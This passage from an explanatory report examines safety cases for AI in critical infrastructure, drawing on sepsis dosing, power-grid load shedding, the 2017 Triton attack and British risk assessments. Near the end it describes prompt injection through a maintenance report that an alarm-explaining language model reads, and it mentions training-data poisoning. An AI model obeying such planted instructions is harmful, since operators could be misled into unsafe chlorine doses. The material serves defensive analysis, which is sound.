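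This is the least mature part of BIG. *Safety Cases* rates sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems, and none gets the top rating on all three. Habli and colleagues accept that such arguments have yet to be independently scrutinised. They also hold that safety depends on context, so a capability test cannot show that a hospital or a power company can safely use the model. The test can still reveal dangers that would be present wherever the model is used, which they compare to common-cause failures.

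### Learning to dose sepsis patients

The paper's most detailed example is about sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A model can learn a dosing policy by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards it for good results. One hazardous scenario at the system level is a sudden change in vasopressor dose, because a sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm.

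The York team checked the model for this hazard in 2,160 patient cases. It counted a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, between one dose and the next, as large. Clinicians had made such a change in 60 cases (3 per cent), while the model recommended one in 756 (35 per cent). The team then altered the training. It gave the model the relative change in dose as an input and added a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

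new loss = old loss + λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75. If the model raises the dose from 0.2 to 1.2, the change is 1.0 and the penalty is 0.25λ. A larger λ discourages large changes more strongly. After retraining, large changes appeared in 170 cases, or 8 per cent.

The example shows how a clinical hazard can be translated into a mathematical penalty, and how the test result can then serve as evidence in the safety case that the hazard is better controlled. It does not show that the model is safe, because the model still makes large changes almost three times as often as clinicians do, and the example sets no acceptable limit. Some patients may also need a sudden change, which the penalty discourages, so fewer large changes may not mean better care.

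Another example, on intravenous infusions in intensive care, shows what the system argument would have to add. Under the written procedure, nurses wait for a prescription before starting a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to start it and write the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first could delay treatment. Habli and colleagues illustrate the ethical layer with a robot that helps people dress at home, so no single example covers all the layers. They call for case studies of real systems and concede that industries adopt safety cases because the method looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

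### Which district loses power first?

When a grid cannot meet demand, its operator disconnects some customers to keep the whole network from failing. Engineers call this load shedding. In this example, which is invented like the chlorine case, an AI system chooses which of a city's four districts to disconnect. The layers of BIG could produce these claims.

| Layer | Claim | Evidence | A result that would count against it |
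|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | No district could reasonably reject the way the system shares out the cuts | Benefits, risks and choices listed by district; an agreement with residents' representatives | One district takes most of the cuts and gets no compensation |
| System | The operator sheds enough load in time, and cuts cause at most two medical emergencies a winter | Simulated shortages; switch tests; drills in which staff take over | A simulated winter with five emergencies |
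| Learned component | The model predicts the medical harm from a cut to within 20 per cent in every district | Records of past cuts that the developers kept out of training | An error of 60 per cent in one district |
| General-purpose model, if there is one | The language model that sorts residents' calls does not overlook medical needs | Red teaming with difficult calls | It files a call about a breathing machine as a billing query |

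Suppose the city expects 36 evenings of shortage, and disconnecting any one district for two hours is enough to end each one. A cut causes an average of 0.05 medical emergencies in Harbour, the poorest district, 0.10 in Mill, 0.15 in Park and 0.50 in Hill, where many residents use breathing machines at home. The operator adds a fairness claim that no district goes without power for more than twice the average time.

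| Policy | Hours without power | Expected emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Always cut Harbour | Harbour 72, others 0 | 1.8 |
| Rotate among Harbour, Mill and Park | 24 each, Hill 0 | 3.6 |
| Rotate among all four | 18 each | 7.2 |

The average is 18 hours per district, so the fairness limit is 36. Always cutting Harbour meets the safety claim but breaks the fairness claim. Both rotas meet the fairness claim but break the safety claim. No other schedule can meet both, because the safest one within the fairness limit gives 18 evenings each to Harbour and Mill and leads to 2.7 emergencies. Training the model better would not help either, because the conflict exists even when every prediction is right.

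Porter and colleagues allow the team to change the system or its surroundings, and that works here. If the operator gives batteries to home patients in Mill, halving the rate there to 0.05, the schedule that alternates between Harbour and Mill leads to 1.8 emergencies and meets both claims. Somebody has to decide who pays for the batteries.

Checking for fairness can also reveal a mistake about safety. Harbour's rate may look low because fewer of its residents have told the power company about their medical equipment. If the true rate is 0.15, always cutting Harbour leads to 5.4 emergencies instead of 1.8. Habli and colleagues describe a technique that could help find such gaps. It scores how unusual each record is, because models tend to make more mistakes on rare cases. Developers then look for what the unusual records have in common. The technique cannot find people who are missing from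 the records, so the operator would also have to ask Harbour's residents about their medical equipment.

The table's four rows omit a further risk. If the water works from the chlorine example is in Harbour, the load-shedding system can cut off the grid supply that the works' boundary assumption partly depends on. Porter and colleagues ask how far the circle of affected people should extend. They leave the question open but warn that narrowing the circle to keep the work manageable can become "a form of wilful myopia".

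### Claims that evidence could refute

A safety case can make a refutable claim about unequal service. "No district goes without power for more than twice the average time" has a measure, a limit and a period, and the operator's own records could prove it false. Choosing the measure is harder, because hours without power don't distinguish a cut on a freezing night from one in mild weather, or a household with a generator from one without. Porter and colleagues say the main practical limitation of their framework is the lack of defined ways to measure such effects. They don't yet know what level of psychological harm, lost privacy or economic exclusion is tolerable.

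Evidence can refute the lower claims, but the top claim is much harder to refute this way. It concerns what people could reasonably reject, which Porter and colleagues stress is different from what people do reject. If 70 per cent of Harbour objected to the system, the system's owners could reply that the objections were unreasonable. The final step to "ethically acceptable" remains a moral judgement. This need not be a defect if the safety case records who made the judgement and why.

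Porter and colleagues do not include a separate claim about public trust. They suggest that people would have good reason to trust a system that satisfies their principles. A city could still write such a claim, for example that the share of residents who follow requests to save electricity falls by no more than five percentage points in the year after the system starts. Meter data could refute this claim, but a price rise or a scandal might cause the same fall, so the city would need to compare its results with those of a similar city without the system. The evidence would also arrive after deployment, when trust had already been lost. And high trust would not prove that the system deserved it, because residents of Hill might be content with an unfair policy that always spared them.

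Public trust matters for safety as well as for politics, although a national risk classification might list it under politics. A grid operator who asks people to save power needs them to believe the request. If they ignore it, the shortage grows and the operator has to cut power to more districts. A claim about trust can therefore support a claim about physical safety, although the four layers of BIG have no set place for such a link.

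### Who may accept a trade-off?

Habli and colleagues answer that the affected people or their representatives, such as regulators, may accept it. Porter and colleagues apply the same thinking to consent: a trusted and trustworthy regulator may give it for people who cannot give it themselves. Residents who share a power line cannot opt out individually, so load shedding would depend heavily on this rule.

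Porter and colleagues borrow "reflective equilibrium" from the philosopher John Rawls for the negotiation. The participants move back and forth between their intuitions about the case, general principles and practical facts about law, money and engineering, and adjust the plan until these fit together. The most vulnerable groups need adequate representation, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, keeps the discussion to reasons that everyone could accept. Porter and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, the process could serve the most powerful.

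The procedure does not settle who appoints Harbour's representatives, or what happens if they refuse to agree. When an unacceptable position cannot be removed, the working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system. That is a sensible default for a new taxi service, which a city can do without. In a power shortage, however, some people lose supply whether or not an AI makes the choice, and the old manual rota may be worse, so refusing to deploy could also harm people. The operator has only minutes to act, while a negotiation takes months. The parties would therefore have to agree on the rules before winter, and the system would have to apply them without adding trade-offs of its own.

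An elected council or a regulator with a legal mandate seems better placed to decide such rules than a team the operator picks. The operator can use the safety case to show the council the options and their consequences, but the safety case cannot give the operator authority to choose among them.

### When the model changes and no correct answer exists

BIG treats a safety case as a living document but concentrates on its structure. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the University of Ottawa, go into more detail on how to keep one current. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence. A claim may assert a property, set a constraint or concern a capability. Arguments include comparison with another system, causal explanation and appeal to a norm. Evidence includes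 test results, expert judgement, formal proof and field data. The types of claim, argument and evidence can overlap, and a single case would normally use several.

They also provide patterns for recurring problems. One is that a company may build on a language model that another firm updates without notice, leaving the company with a model it hasn't assured. They propose tying each claim to current measurements and updating the case after every round of design or testing. They suggest three tools for this: a builder for developers, a validator for regulators or accredited reviewers, and a registry that stores approved versions for later audits. If the call-sorting model in the load-shedding example changed overnight, the operator could trace which claims depended on it and repeat the tests supporting them. The operator would still need to learn of the change in time, or keep the old version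 running until the tests were complete.

Another pattern deals with missing ground truth, where nobody has a set of correct answers to check the system against. For example, no record shows which district *should* have lost power last January. Lee and colleagues therefore argue from marginal risk, the risk a new system adds compared with the existing arrangement. The wildfire limit of 52 false alarms a month already works this way, as does the comparison between the sepsis model and clinicians. But Lee and colleagues observe that the older systems used as baselines were often never formally certified. If the manual rota has cut Harbour's power most often for 20 years, an AI that is "no worse than the rota" continues the injustice. Such a comparison also needs BIG's check on existing inequalities.

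Lee and colleagues apply their method to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. Such a system may treat a bidder unfairly, but it does not control a physical process, so the study offers little evidence about how the templates would work in a control room.

### The uncertainty that remains

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) are more doubtful about how much any argument can achieve. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, they aim for the level of integrity that engineers expect of conventional safety-critical systems, but find gaps in the assurance of autonomous AI that stand in the way. They conclude that combining several extensions of current practice may reduce these gaps, but that some uncertainty will inevitably remain because both the systems and their environments are complex.

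One of their recommendations is to build causal models of the system and its environment, which set out what affects what. Engineers can then state more rigorously whether their safety requirements are complete and consistent. In the load-shedding example, such a model would show that cold weather raises demand for electricity and makes power cuts more dangerous. Shortages would then tend to fall on the evenings when a cut does most harm, so rates calculated from cuts in all seasons would be too low. If cold doubled every rate, the schedule with the batteries would lead to 3.6 emergencies and fail the safety claim it had appeared to meet.

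A causal model contains only the causes that somebody thought to include. Burton and colleagues therefore want assurance to be iterative and "reflective", meaning that it should show how strong or weak each safety claim is. The load-shedding operator could report the range of 1.8 to 3.6 emergencies, explain that the spread is due to cold weather, and recalculate after the first freezing week. The council would then know when it approved the rules that the limit of two emergencies might not hold.

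## The 2017 attack on a plant's safety system, and security in the safety case

In the load-shedding example, cold weather happened to raise demand and make power cuts more dangerous at the same time. An intruder can deliberately make two such problems occur together. In 2017, intruders reached the system meant to shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia before a fault could hurt anyone. Public accounts of the attack describe no role for AI, but the case is relevant because operators who let an AI model control a process usually rely on this kind of system to catch the model's mistakes.

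### Two shutdowns that nobody could explain

Engineers call this kind of protection a safety instrumented system. It is a larger version of the trip at the water works, with its own sensors, controllers and valves. E&E News, an energy news service, identified the plant as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea coast. One Saturday in June 2017 a safety controller shut down part of the complex. Specialists from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested the controller on site and took it back to their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline. Engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor.

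This time the investigators searched more widely. They noticed odd traffic between the office network and the operational workstations, which plants normally keep apart, and then found malicious software on at least six safety controllers. Researchers named it Triton, or Trisis. The plant stayed shut for more than a week. The lead investigator said the worst case would have been explosions or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

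In *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, a report for the American research organisation MITRE, Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) describe Triton as the first publicly reported malware to target a safety instrumented system. They write that it caused lost production and revenue but no physical damage, and that nobody had confidently identified the company attacked. Hart Energy notes that the American indictment does not name the refinery, while the British government says it is in Saudi Arabia, so its identification as Petro Rabigh is based mainly on press reports.

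According to a responder quoted in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, the manufacturer did not recognise the June incident as an attack, and the intruders stayed in the network unnoticed. The only visible sign that somebody had tampered with the plant's protection was an unnecessary shutdown, which is easy to misread. Engineers call such a shutdown a "safe failure" because it leaves the process in a safe state, and they usually record it as a costly nuisance.

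### Attribution and intent

The United States sanctioned the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian government institute in Moscow, in October 2020, and three of its employees in March 2022. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced the March sanctions in the press release *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War* (2022), which holds the institute responsible for building the tool. Britain also sanctioned the institute on 24 March 2022.

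On the same day, American prosecutors unsealed charges against one of the three, the programmer Evgeny Gladkikh. The indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while appearing to run normally, and that a fault in the attempt set off both shutdowns. Gladkikh is presumed innocent unless convicted.

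The accounts differ somewhat on what the intruders wanted. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2022) cites evidence that they shut the plant down by accident while trying to cause "a highly dangerous physical consequence", possibly an explosion. Sources told E&E News that the intruders meant to keep their access and wait. In both accounts, the shutdown was a mistake, and without it the plant would have kept running with a safety system that the intruders could disable.

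### What happens when control and protection fail together

As in the chlorine case, a conventional safety argument for such a plant assumes that control and protection fail independently. The Treasury lists the safety system and the distributed control system, which runs the ordinary process, among the targets. Someone with access to both can create a dangerous condition and remove the protection against it.

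Some invented figures show how much depends on this assumption. An AI controller gives 2 unsafe commands a year, and a separate trip fails on 1 demand in 100. If the two fail independently,

hazardous events a year = 2 × 0.01 = 0.02

or one in 50 years. Now suppose that 5 per cent of the unsafe commands have a cause that also disables the trip. The trip never works for those commands, and for the other 95 per cent it still fails once in 100 demands:

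hazardous events a year = 2 × (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05) = 0.119

This is about one event every eight years, or six times as many as before. The shared causes contribute 0.1 of the 0.119 events per year, so a better trip would hardly reduce the total.

| Arrangement | Hazardous events a year |
|---|---|
| No shared causes | 0.02 |
| 5 per cent shared causes | 0.119 |
| The same, with a trip that is ten times more reliable | 0.102 |
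| The same, with a second trip exposed to the same causes | 0.100 |
| The original trip, with shared causes cut to 1 per cent | 0.040 |
| The original trip and 5 per cent shared causes, plus a mechanical relief valve that fails once in 100 demands for reasons of its own | 0.0012 |

Pressure opens a relief valve, so nobody can switch it off over a network. Jeffries and colleagues recommend physical layers of protection such as relief valves and dikes that contain spills. They add that safety systems can use relays, which are simple electrical switches less vulnerable to cyberattack than software.

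Common-cause failures can also arise in many ways without an attack. The controller and the trip may share a power supply, sit in the same room when it floods, contain the same programmer's mistake, or be serviced by the same technician. Several tools built on one AI model may share its errors. Engineers look for these shared dependencies by tracing everything each barrier needs to work. Then they separate the equipment, choose different designs for it, and assign the maintenance to different people on different days.

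Maintenance records can suggest whether 5 per cent is a sensible share for accidental causes, but they help much less with attacks. An intruder who controls both systems disables the trip for every unsafe command they send, so the unknown is how often an intruder gains that control. One success in 50 years would add 0.02 events a year, as much as the entire first estimate. Few plants have records from which to calculate this rate.

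### Attack among the causes of a hazard

Security-informed safety treats deliberate attack as a cause of hazards. In *Security Informed Safety*, an article for the consultancy Adelard, Netkachova and Bloomfield say a safety case that ignores security is incomplete and unconvincing. They also warn that the "air gap", the supposed isolation of a control system from outside networks, is often a myth.

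Their method extends the hazard and operability study, or Hazop. In an ordinary Hazop, a team works through the design part by part, applying guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "late" to each flow or signal. For each deviation, the team records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards. Netkachova and Bloomfield add security guidewords and bring security specialists into the team.

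At the water works from the chlorine example, the team might apply the word "more" to the reading that the trip receives, meaning that the reading is higher than the true amount of chlorine. Safety engineers would list a drifting sensor and the shared test kit among the causes. A security specialist would add someone changing the calibration on purpose, and would ask whether the same person could reach the control sensor. If so, both sensors could give the same false reading, and the trip would not act. Having staff test a sample by hand, with a different kit, would guard against all of these causes.

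The next step is to write security claims beneath the safety claims that depend on them, as shown here for two claims from the water works.

| Safety claim | Security claim beneath it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The trip fails at most once in 100 demands | Nobody can change its settings over a network | A physical inspection of the wiring; a failed attempt by hired testers |
| | Staff would find an unauthorised change within a week | Weekly comparison with a signed copy of the settings; drills with planted changes |
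| | No contractor can alter both the controller and the trip | Access records; separate keys |
| The adviser gives no recommendation in unfamiliar water | Updates reach the adviser only after the works has tested them | Update log; test results |

If the hired testers get through, the claim about the trip no longer holds either, however many weekly tests the trip has passed, because those tests only show how often it breaks down by itself.

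Security claims also go out of date as attackers become more capable, which generally doesn't happen to claims about valves. Netkachova and Bloomfield point out that the resulting weakening of controls may shorten the equipment's useful life. They want more scrutiny of the supply chain and of whether an intruder could use the device to attack other systems. A plant that reviewed its safety case every five years would need to review the security claims more often, and whenever a supplier reported a weakness.

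The same discipline can also show that a threat is exaggerated. At a conference in 2013, a researcher used a flight simulator to show how he could take over an aircraft with an Android phone. Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that a proper case would require checking whether the simulator represented certified flight systems, and that it did not. As with the airspace twin, such a demonstration is evidence only about a model until someone shows that the model is close enough to the real system.

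Their article draws on Adelard's own consulting work and does not compare plants that use the method with plants that do not. The reasoning is still persuasive, because a team that never asks about attacks is unlikely to notice that the same password gives access to both barriers.

### An urgent patch and other conflicts

Safety engineers prefer not to change a system once they have tested it, but security engineers want to fix a weakness before an attacker uses it. Suppose the supplier of the trip announces a serious flaw and releases a patch. The water works ran all 312 of its successful tests on the old software. If it installs the patch immediately, it will depend on a trip with no test record. If it waits three months for a full set of tests, it will run a trip with a flaw that attackers can read about.

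The works also has options between these two. It can immediately disconnect the trip from every network, which closes most routes to the flaw, and have staff check the water by hand every hour. Meanwhile, its engineers install the patch on a spare controller and repeat the tests that the change could affect. They then install it on the real trip during planned maintenance. The safety case should specify who may make this decision and how long the temporary arrangement can last, so that staff don't have to work this out at short notice.

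Safety and security can also conflict over whether a system should stop when something fails. Many railways and power plants do, and Netkachova and Bloomfield observe that this makes it relatively easy for an attacker to deny people the service. The Saudi plant could shut down safely, but it lost more than a week of production. Shutting down a power grid is itself harmful because people lose electricity. In December 2015 attackers disconnected 30 substations in Ukraine and, by the count Netkachova and Bloomfield cite, cut off 80,000 customers. They conclude that infrastructure needs resilience, meaning the ability to recover and adapt, as well as safety.

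### The standards that join the two fields

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards for both functional safety and industrial cybersecurity. IEC 61508 covers the functional safety of electrical and programmable systems. It requires engineers to identify the hazards, decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and assign the function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a trip that acts only occasionally, level 2 means failing on at least 1 in 1,000 demands but fewer than 1 in 100. The standard also requires engineers to allow for common-cause failures between redundant channels. Its 2010 edition includes malevolent and unauthorised action in the hazard analysis. Where such action is reasonably foreseeable, it recommends analysing the security threats and refers engineers to IEC 62443 for that analysis.

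IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, requires the owner to divide the plant into zones with similar security needs, control the connections between them, and set a target security level for each zone. The levels run from 1 to 4, rising with the skill, resources and motivation of the attacker the zone must withstand. They are not probabilities, so security level 3 does not correspond to safety integrity level 3. One part, IEC 62443-3-2, requires the owner to separate safety equipment from other equipment or treat the whole mixed zone as safety-related. Jeffries and colleagues found that the Triton victim had not properly separated its safety network.

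IEC TR 63069, a technical report from 2019, gives guidance on using the two together but imposes no requirements. It advises that security measures should protect the safety functions, that safety functions should not weaken security, and that engineers should resolve any incompatibility between them. Safety engineers then evaluate their functions assuming that the security measures are effective. This lets each profession keep its own methods, which may suit a company whose cyber and physical duties come from different laws. But it also means the safety case depends on an assumption that security is effective. At the Saudi plant that assumption was false by June 2017 at the latest, and the people responsible for safety did not know. A safety case that follows the report therefore needs a claim about how quickly the security staff would tell the safety staff of a break-in.

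### Guarding the AI or assuring it

An operator that wants AI in the control loop can take one of two approaches, which *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls the trustworthiness and dependability perspectives. In the first, engineers try to assure the AI itself through careful training, testing and internal restrictions. In the second, they trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems, some of which they can assure by conventional means.

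Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards because testing can support a modest reliability claim but not an extreme one. A trip that failed on 1 demand in 100 would have only a 4 per cent chance of passing 312 tests in a row, so the water works had fair grounds for its claim. As a rule of thumb, a claim of at most one failure in *n* demands needs about 3*n* trials without a failure. The most critical computer-based systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands, which would take about 3 billion trials. The chlorine adviser makes 35,040 recommendations a year, so it would need more than 85,000 years to complete that many.

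In conventional systems, engineers bridge that gap by understanding the design almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this currently infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and cannot inspect its workings in enough detail. They call proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" speculative. This leaves fault tolerance, in which another component catches an error before it does harm, and resilience, in which the organisation recovers afterwards.

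A safety case can take more or less "credit" for the AI, depending on how much it relies on evidence about the model's own behaviour. If it takes no credit, the argument must hold even when the model gives the worst possible command. A case that takes full credit needs no guard, but it then depends entirely on assuring the model, which is difficult.

The guard at the water works is easy to build because it compares one number with two limits. A guard for an automated train is harder to build because it must detect whether somebody is on the track. Engineers can assure a simple laser scanner by conventional methods, but it will stop the train for any object, even a plastic bag. A camera with AI can tell a person from a bag, but the guard then contains the kind of component it was supposed to guard against. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems face this difficulty and therefore need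 both perspectives.

They suggest several ways to limit the trust that a perceiving guard requires. Engineers can use different kinds of sensor, require explanations that a simpler program can check, or restrict the guard to a narrow set of conditions, which they call a micro-ODD (operational design domain). For the train, this could mean one stretch of track in daylight. Engineers can also layer the guards, with a simpler guard monitoring the AI guard and a conventionally engineered one at the end. The layers should not be trained on the same images. If the train's driving system and its guard both trained on images with too little fog, they may both miss the same person, which would reintroduce the 5 per cent of shared causes.

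Guarding looks like the better choice where a few physical measurements, such as pressure, temperature or chlorine level, define the danger. The guard remains useful when the supplier replaces the model, and engineers have decades of experience with such devices. It covers less when the harm is harder to measure. In the load-shedding example, a guard could stop the AI from disconnecting a hospital or exceeding a district's limit on hours. It could not check whether the AI had correctly predicted the medical harm in each district, so the safety case would have to rely partly on the model. After Triton, any argument that relies on a guard also has to include evidence that an intruder cannot disable it.

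### What the joint guidance of December 2025 asks of operators

Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and the other partners. The voluntary guidance asks operators to understand AI, consider whether they need it in their operational technology, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes.

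Much of the advice is close to the dependability perspective. Operators should first check whether an established technology would do the job. They should send data out of the OT network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection back in. They should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should set the performance and safety thresholds at which that happens. They should test the system first on purpose-built equipment, then on realistic hardware, before putting it into production. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose any AI in their products, report signs that it can give improper advice, and state when the operator can switch it off.

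CISA and its partners also recognise that an AI system creates new ways for the plant as a whole to fail. They ask operators to cover these failures in their existing safety procedures and incident plans, and to include how to bypass or replace the AI. This is close to what a security-informed Hazop would produce, although each operator still sets the thresholds and acceptable failure rates.

The agencies want operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. Triton adds another reason for caution, because the engineers in the Saudi control room were watching their screens and saw nothing abnormal. A person is an independent barrier only if they have an independent source of information. The guidance partly addresses this by recommending that staff learn to check AI output against other sensors and their own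 senses, and keep up their manual skills.

Operators should also know how an AI system's false alarms compare with the number of real faults. Suppose a fault is present in 1 hour out of 1,000, and an AI monitor detects 99 per cent of faults but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of normal hours. Over 100,000 hours it would report 99 real faults and 999 false ones, so only one alarm in 11 would be real. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms, so a monitor with a high detection rate can still make the plant less safe.

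Some of the agencies' advice conflicts. They recommend updating models continuously with new OT data to improve their precision, but every update raises the same problem as the patch, because the earlier tests were done on a model the operator no longer uses. They also ask for validation in simulated environments before deployment. A cautious operator would update no more often than it can test, and would keep the previous version ready.

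The agencies use firmer wording about large language models (LLMs) than elsewhere, writing that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. They say that in current practice, predictive models typically work close to the physical process, while LLMs serve the business networks, possibly with data exported from the plant. The advice rules out using an LLM to trip the plant. It is less clear about an LLM that explains an alarm to an operator who then makes the safety decision, though the agencies warn that false information given to decision makers can lead to unsafe conditions and damaged equipment.

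## The British division of AI risks into digital, political and physical

The joint guidance of December 2025 addresses operators of individual plants, while a national government must decide which dangers should get money and attention first. The UK government tried to do this for generative AI in October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. Its six-page *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* sorts the risks into digital, political and physical domains.

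Generative AI means systems that create new content, such as text, images or audio. That scope leaves out much of the AI used in infrastructure. The chlorine adviser recommends a number and the load-shedding system predicts medical harm, so neither clearly counts as generative AI.

Officials found the implications hard to assess, partly because the technology was changing quickly and nobody agreed on how to compare models. They therefore kept to the main risks, looked no further than 2025 and excluded military uses. They drew on existing and new research, intelligence assessments and expert views, but did not cite individual sources. Some secrecy is unavoidable with intelligence, but readers cannot trace a forecast back to its evidence, as a reviewer of an assurance case would expect to do.

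### Definitions and degrees of probability

The UK government defines a risk as "a situation involving exposure to detrimental impacts" and a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". The definition of risk does not include likelihood or severity, although officials rank the risks by both. Safety and security are defined together as the protection, wellbeing and autonomy of civil society and the population. The assessment can therefore include both faults and attacks, though only attacks can be classed as threats.

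Many of the forecasts use words with fixed meanings. The annex ends with a "probability yardstick" that translates each phrase into a range.

| Phrase | Probability | A forecast that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 |
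| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI speeds up some related technologies, such as quantum computing |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Physical risks rise as generative AI enters more physical systems |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Regulation around the world fails to anticipate future developments |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Risks emerge that nobody anticipated |

The yardstick stops readers from attaching their own numbers to a word like "unlikely", which many people would take to mean much less than one chance in three. But it is too coarse for engineering. A trip that fails on 1 demand in 25 and a trip that fails on 1 in 10,000 would both have a "remote chance" of failing, though the first is 400 times as likely to fail. The yardstick also gives no range for "could", the word officials used when they wrote that synthetic media could make up a large proportion of online content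 by 2026.

### How the government ranked the domains

Officials judged digital risks the most likely to occur by 2025 and the most damaging. Their examples include cyber-attacks, fraud, impersonation and images of child sexual abuse. The second category was risks to political systems and societies, such as the manipulation and deception of whole populations. Officials expected these to become as significant as the digital risks.

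The British assessment said less about physical risks, which it said would "likely rise" as generative AI became part of more physical systems, including critical infrastructure and the built environment. It gave no estimate of their size. It probably ranked them low because little generative AI was connected to machinery in 2023. If so, the ranking was a judgement about adoption up to 2025, and a water company could not conclude from it that physical failures matter less than fraud.

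In the annex, the UK government wrote of "at least three overlapping domains" and warned that the risks would not occur in isolation and were likely to compound one another. The annex's weakness is that this warning stays general. Officials do not work through a case in which a risk passes from one domain to another, or suggest who should track such a risk.

### Where the three domains came from

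The same three names appear in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report that 26 researchers published five years earlier, after a workshop in Oxford. It considered how criminals, terrorists and states might use AI against others within about five years. Digital security covered automated cyber-attacks and attacks on weaknesses in AI systems themselves. Physical security covered drones and other weapons, and the subversion of "cyber-physical" systems, for example to make driverless cars crash. Political security covered surveillance, propaganda and deception.

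The annex cites no source for its division, but it is fairly safe to infer that the division comes from the 2018 report. Another British report, also from 2023, *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023), credits the three domains to Brundage and colleagues and sorts malicious uses of generative AI into them. Its researchers work at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, which also helped to build the airspace twin.

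This history partly explains why the division is awkward. Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate attempts to undermine somebody's security. They left out unintended harm, indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise when well-meaning parties interact, such as competing companies cutting corners on safety. They called these real and urgent but beyond their scope. Their scheme would have no place for the faulty update that misleads 200 water works on the same day, since nobody intends it.

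Their domains also overlapped from the start, because they classify some attacks by method and others by result. If somebody corrupted the chlorine adviser's training data so that it recommended doses that were too low, the method would be data poisoning, which is one of their examples of a digital attack. The result would be a subverted cyber-physical system, which they list as physical. This overlap does little harm in a survey of possible attacks, since readers learn about the danger under either heading, but it causes more trouble when a government uses the headings to divide up responsibility.

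Janjeva and colleagues interviewed or held focus groups with 50 people from government, industry, universities and civil society between June and September 2023. They concluded that a focus on malice was incomplete and added a separate group of risks called "improper AI adoption", meaning misguided decisions to acquire and use AI. Many interviewees considered such incidental risks a bigger danger than hostile states or lone attackers. This finding reflects the opinions of people the researchers chose for their expertise and does not measure how often either kind of harm occurs.

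### Where infrastructure falls

Critical infrastructure is the leading example of a physical risk in the annex's overview. Officials then describe six types of risk without assigning them to the digital, political or physical domains, and infrastructure appears in two of the six. Under "increased digital vulnerabilities", they warn that using AI in critical functions gives attackers new methods, such as poisoning training data or "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in the material a model reads. Under "insecure use and misuse", they list data leaks, discrimination, bad decisions based on false output, and dependence on fragile supply chains that a few firms control. They add that inappropriate use by any large organisation could lead to cascading failures.

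None of the six types is a physical breakdown of infrastructure. The most obviously physical one, "weapon instruction", concerns the knowledge that violent attackers could gain from a model. So the annex gives infrastructure as its example of physical risk but discusses it only in terms of cybersecurity and careless use.

A single installation at the water works could fit every entry. For example, the works might give its operators a language model that explains alarms. If an intruder plants an instruction in a maintenance report that the model reads, the works has a digital vulnerability. If the model produces a false reason to ignore a low chlorine reading without any tampering, that is insecure use. Either way, an operator may leave the dose too low, and the harm to the town is physical. The engineers would record one hazard, too little chlorine in the outgoing water, with the planted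 instruction and the false reason as two of its causes.

Janjeva and colleagues placed critical national infrastructure under improper adoption, outside the three domains. Many of their interviewees thought generative AI too unreliable for safety-critical systems. Staff in these industries tend to avoid risk and are used to several layers of safeguards, but one interviewee feared that people who felt they were in a race might put models into such systems before the models were ready. The researchers also noted that even if a plant keeps generative AI away from its controls, its suppliers may use the technology to design documents, make decisions and write emails, and an error there could affect the plant in ways that are hard to trace. They recommended "red lines" for the highest-risk settings, such as decision-making within critical national infrastructure.

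### The Medicare portal and the actor with intent

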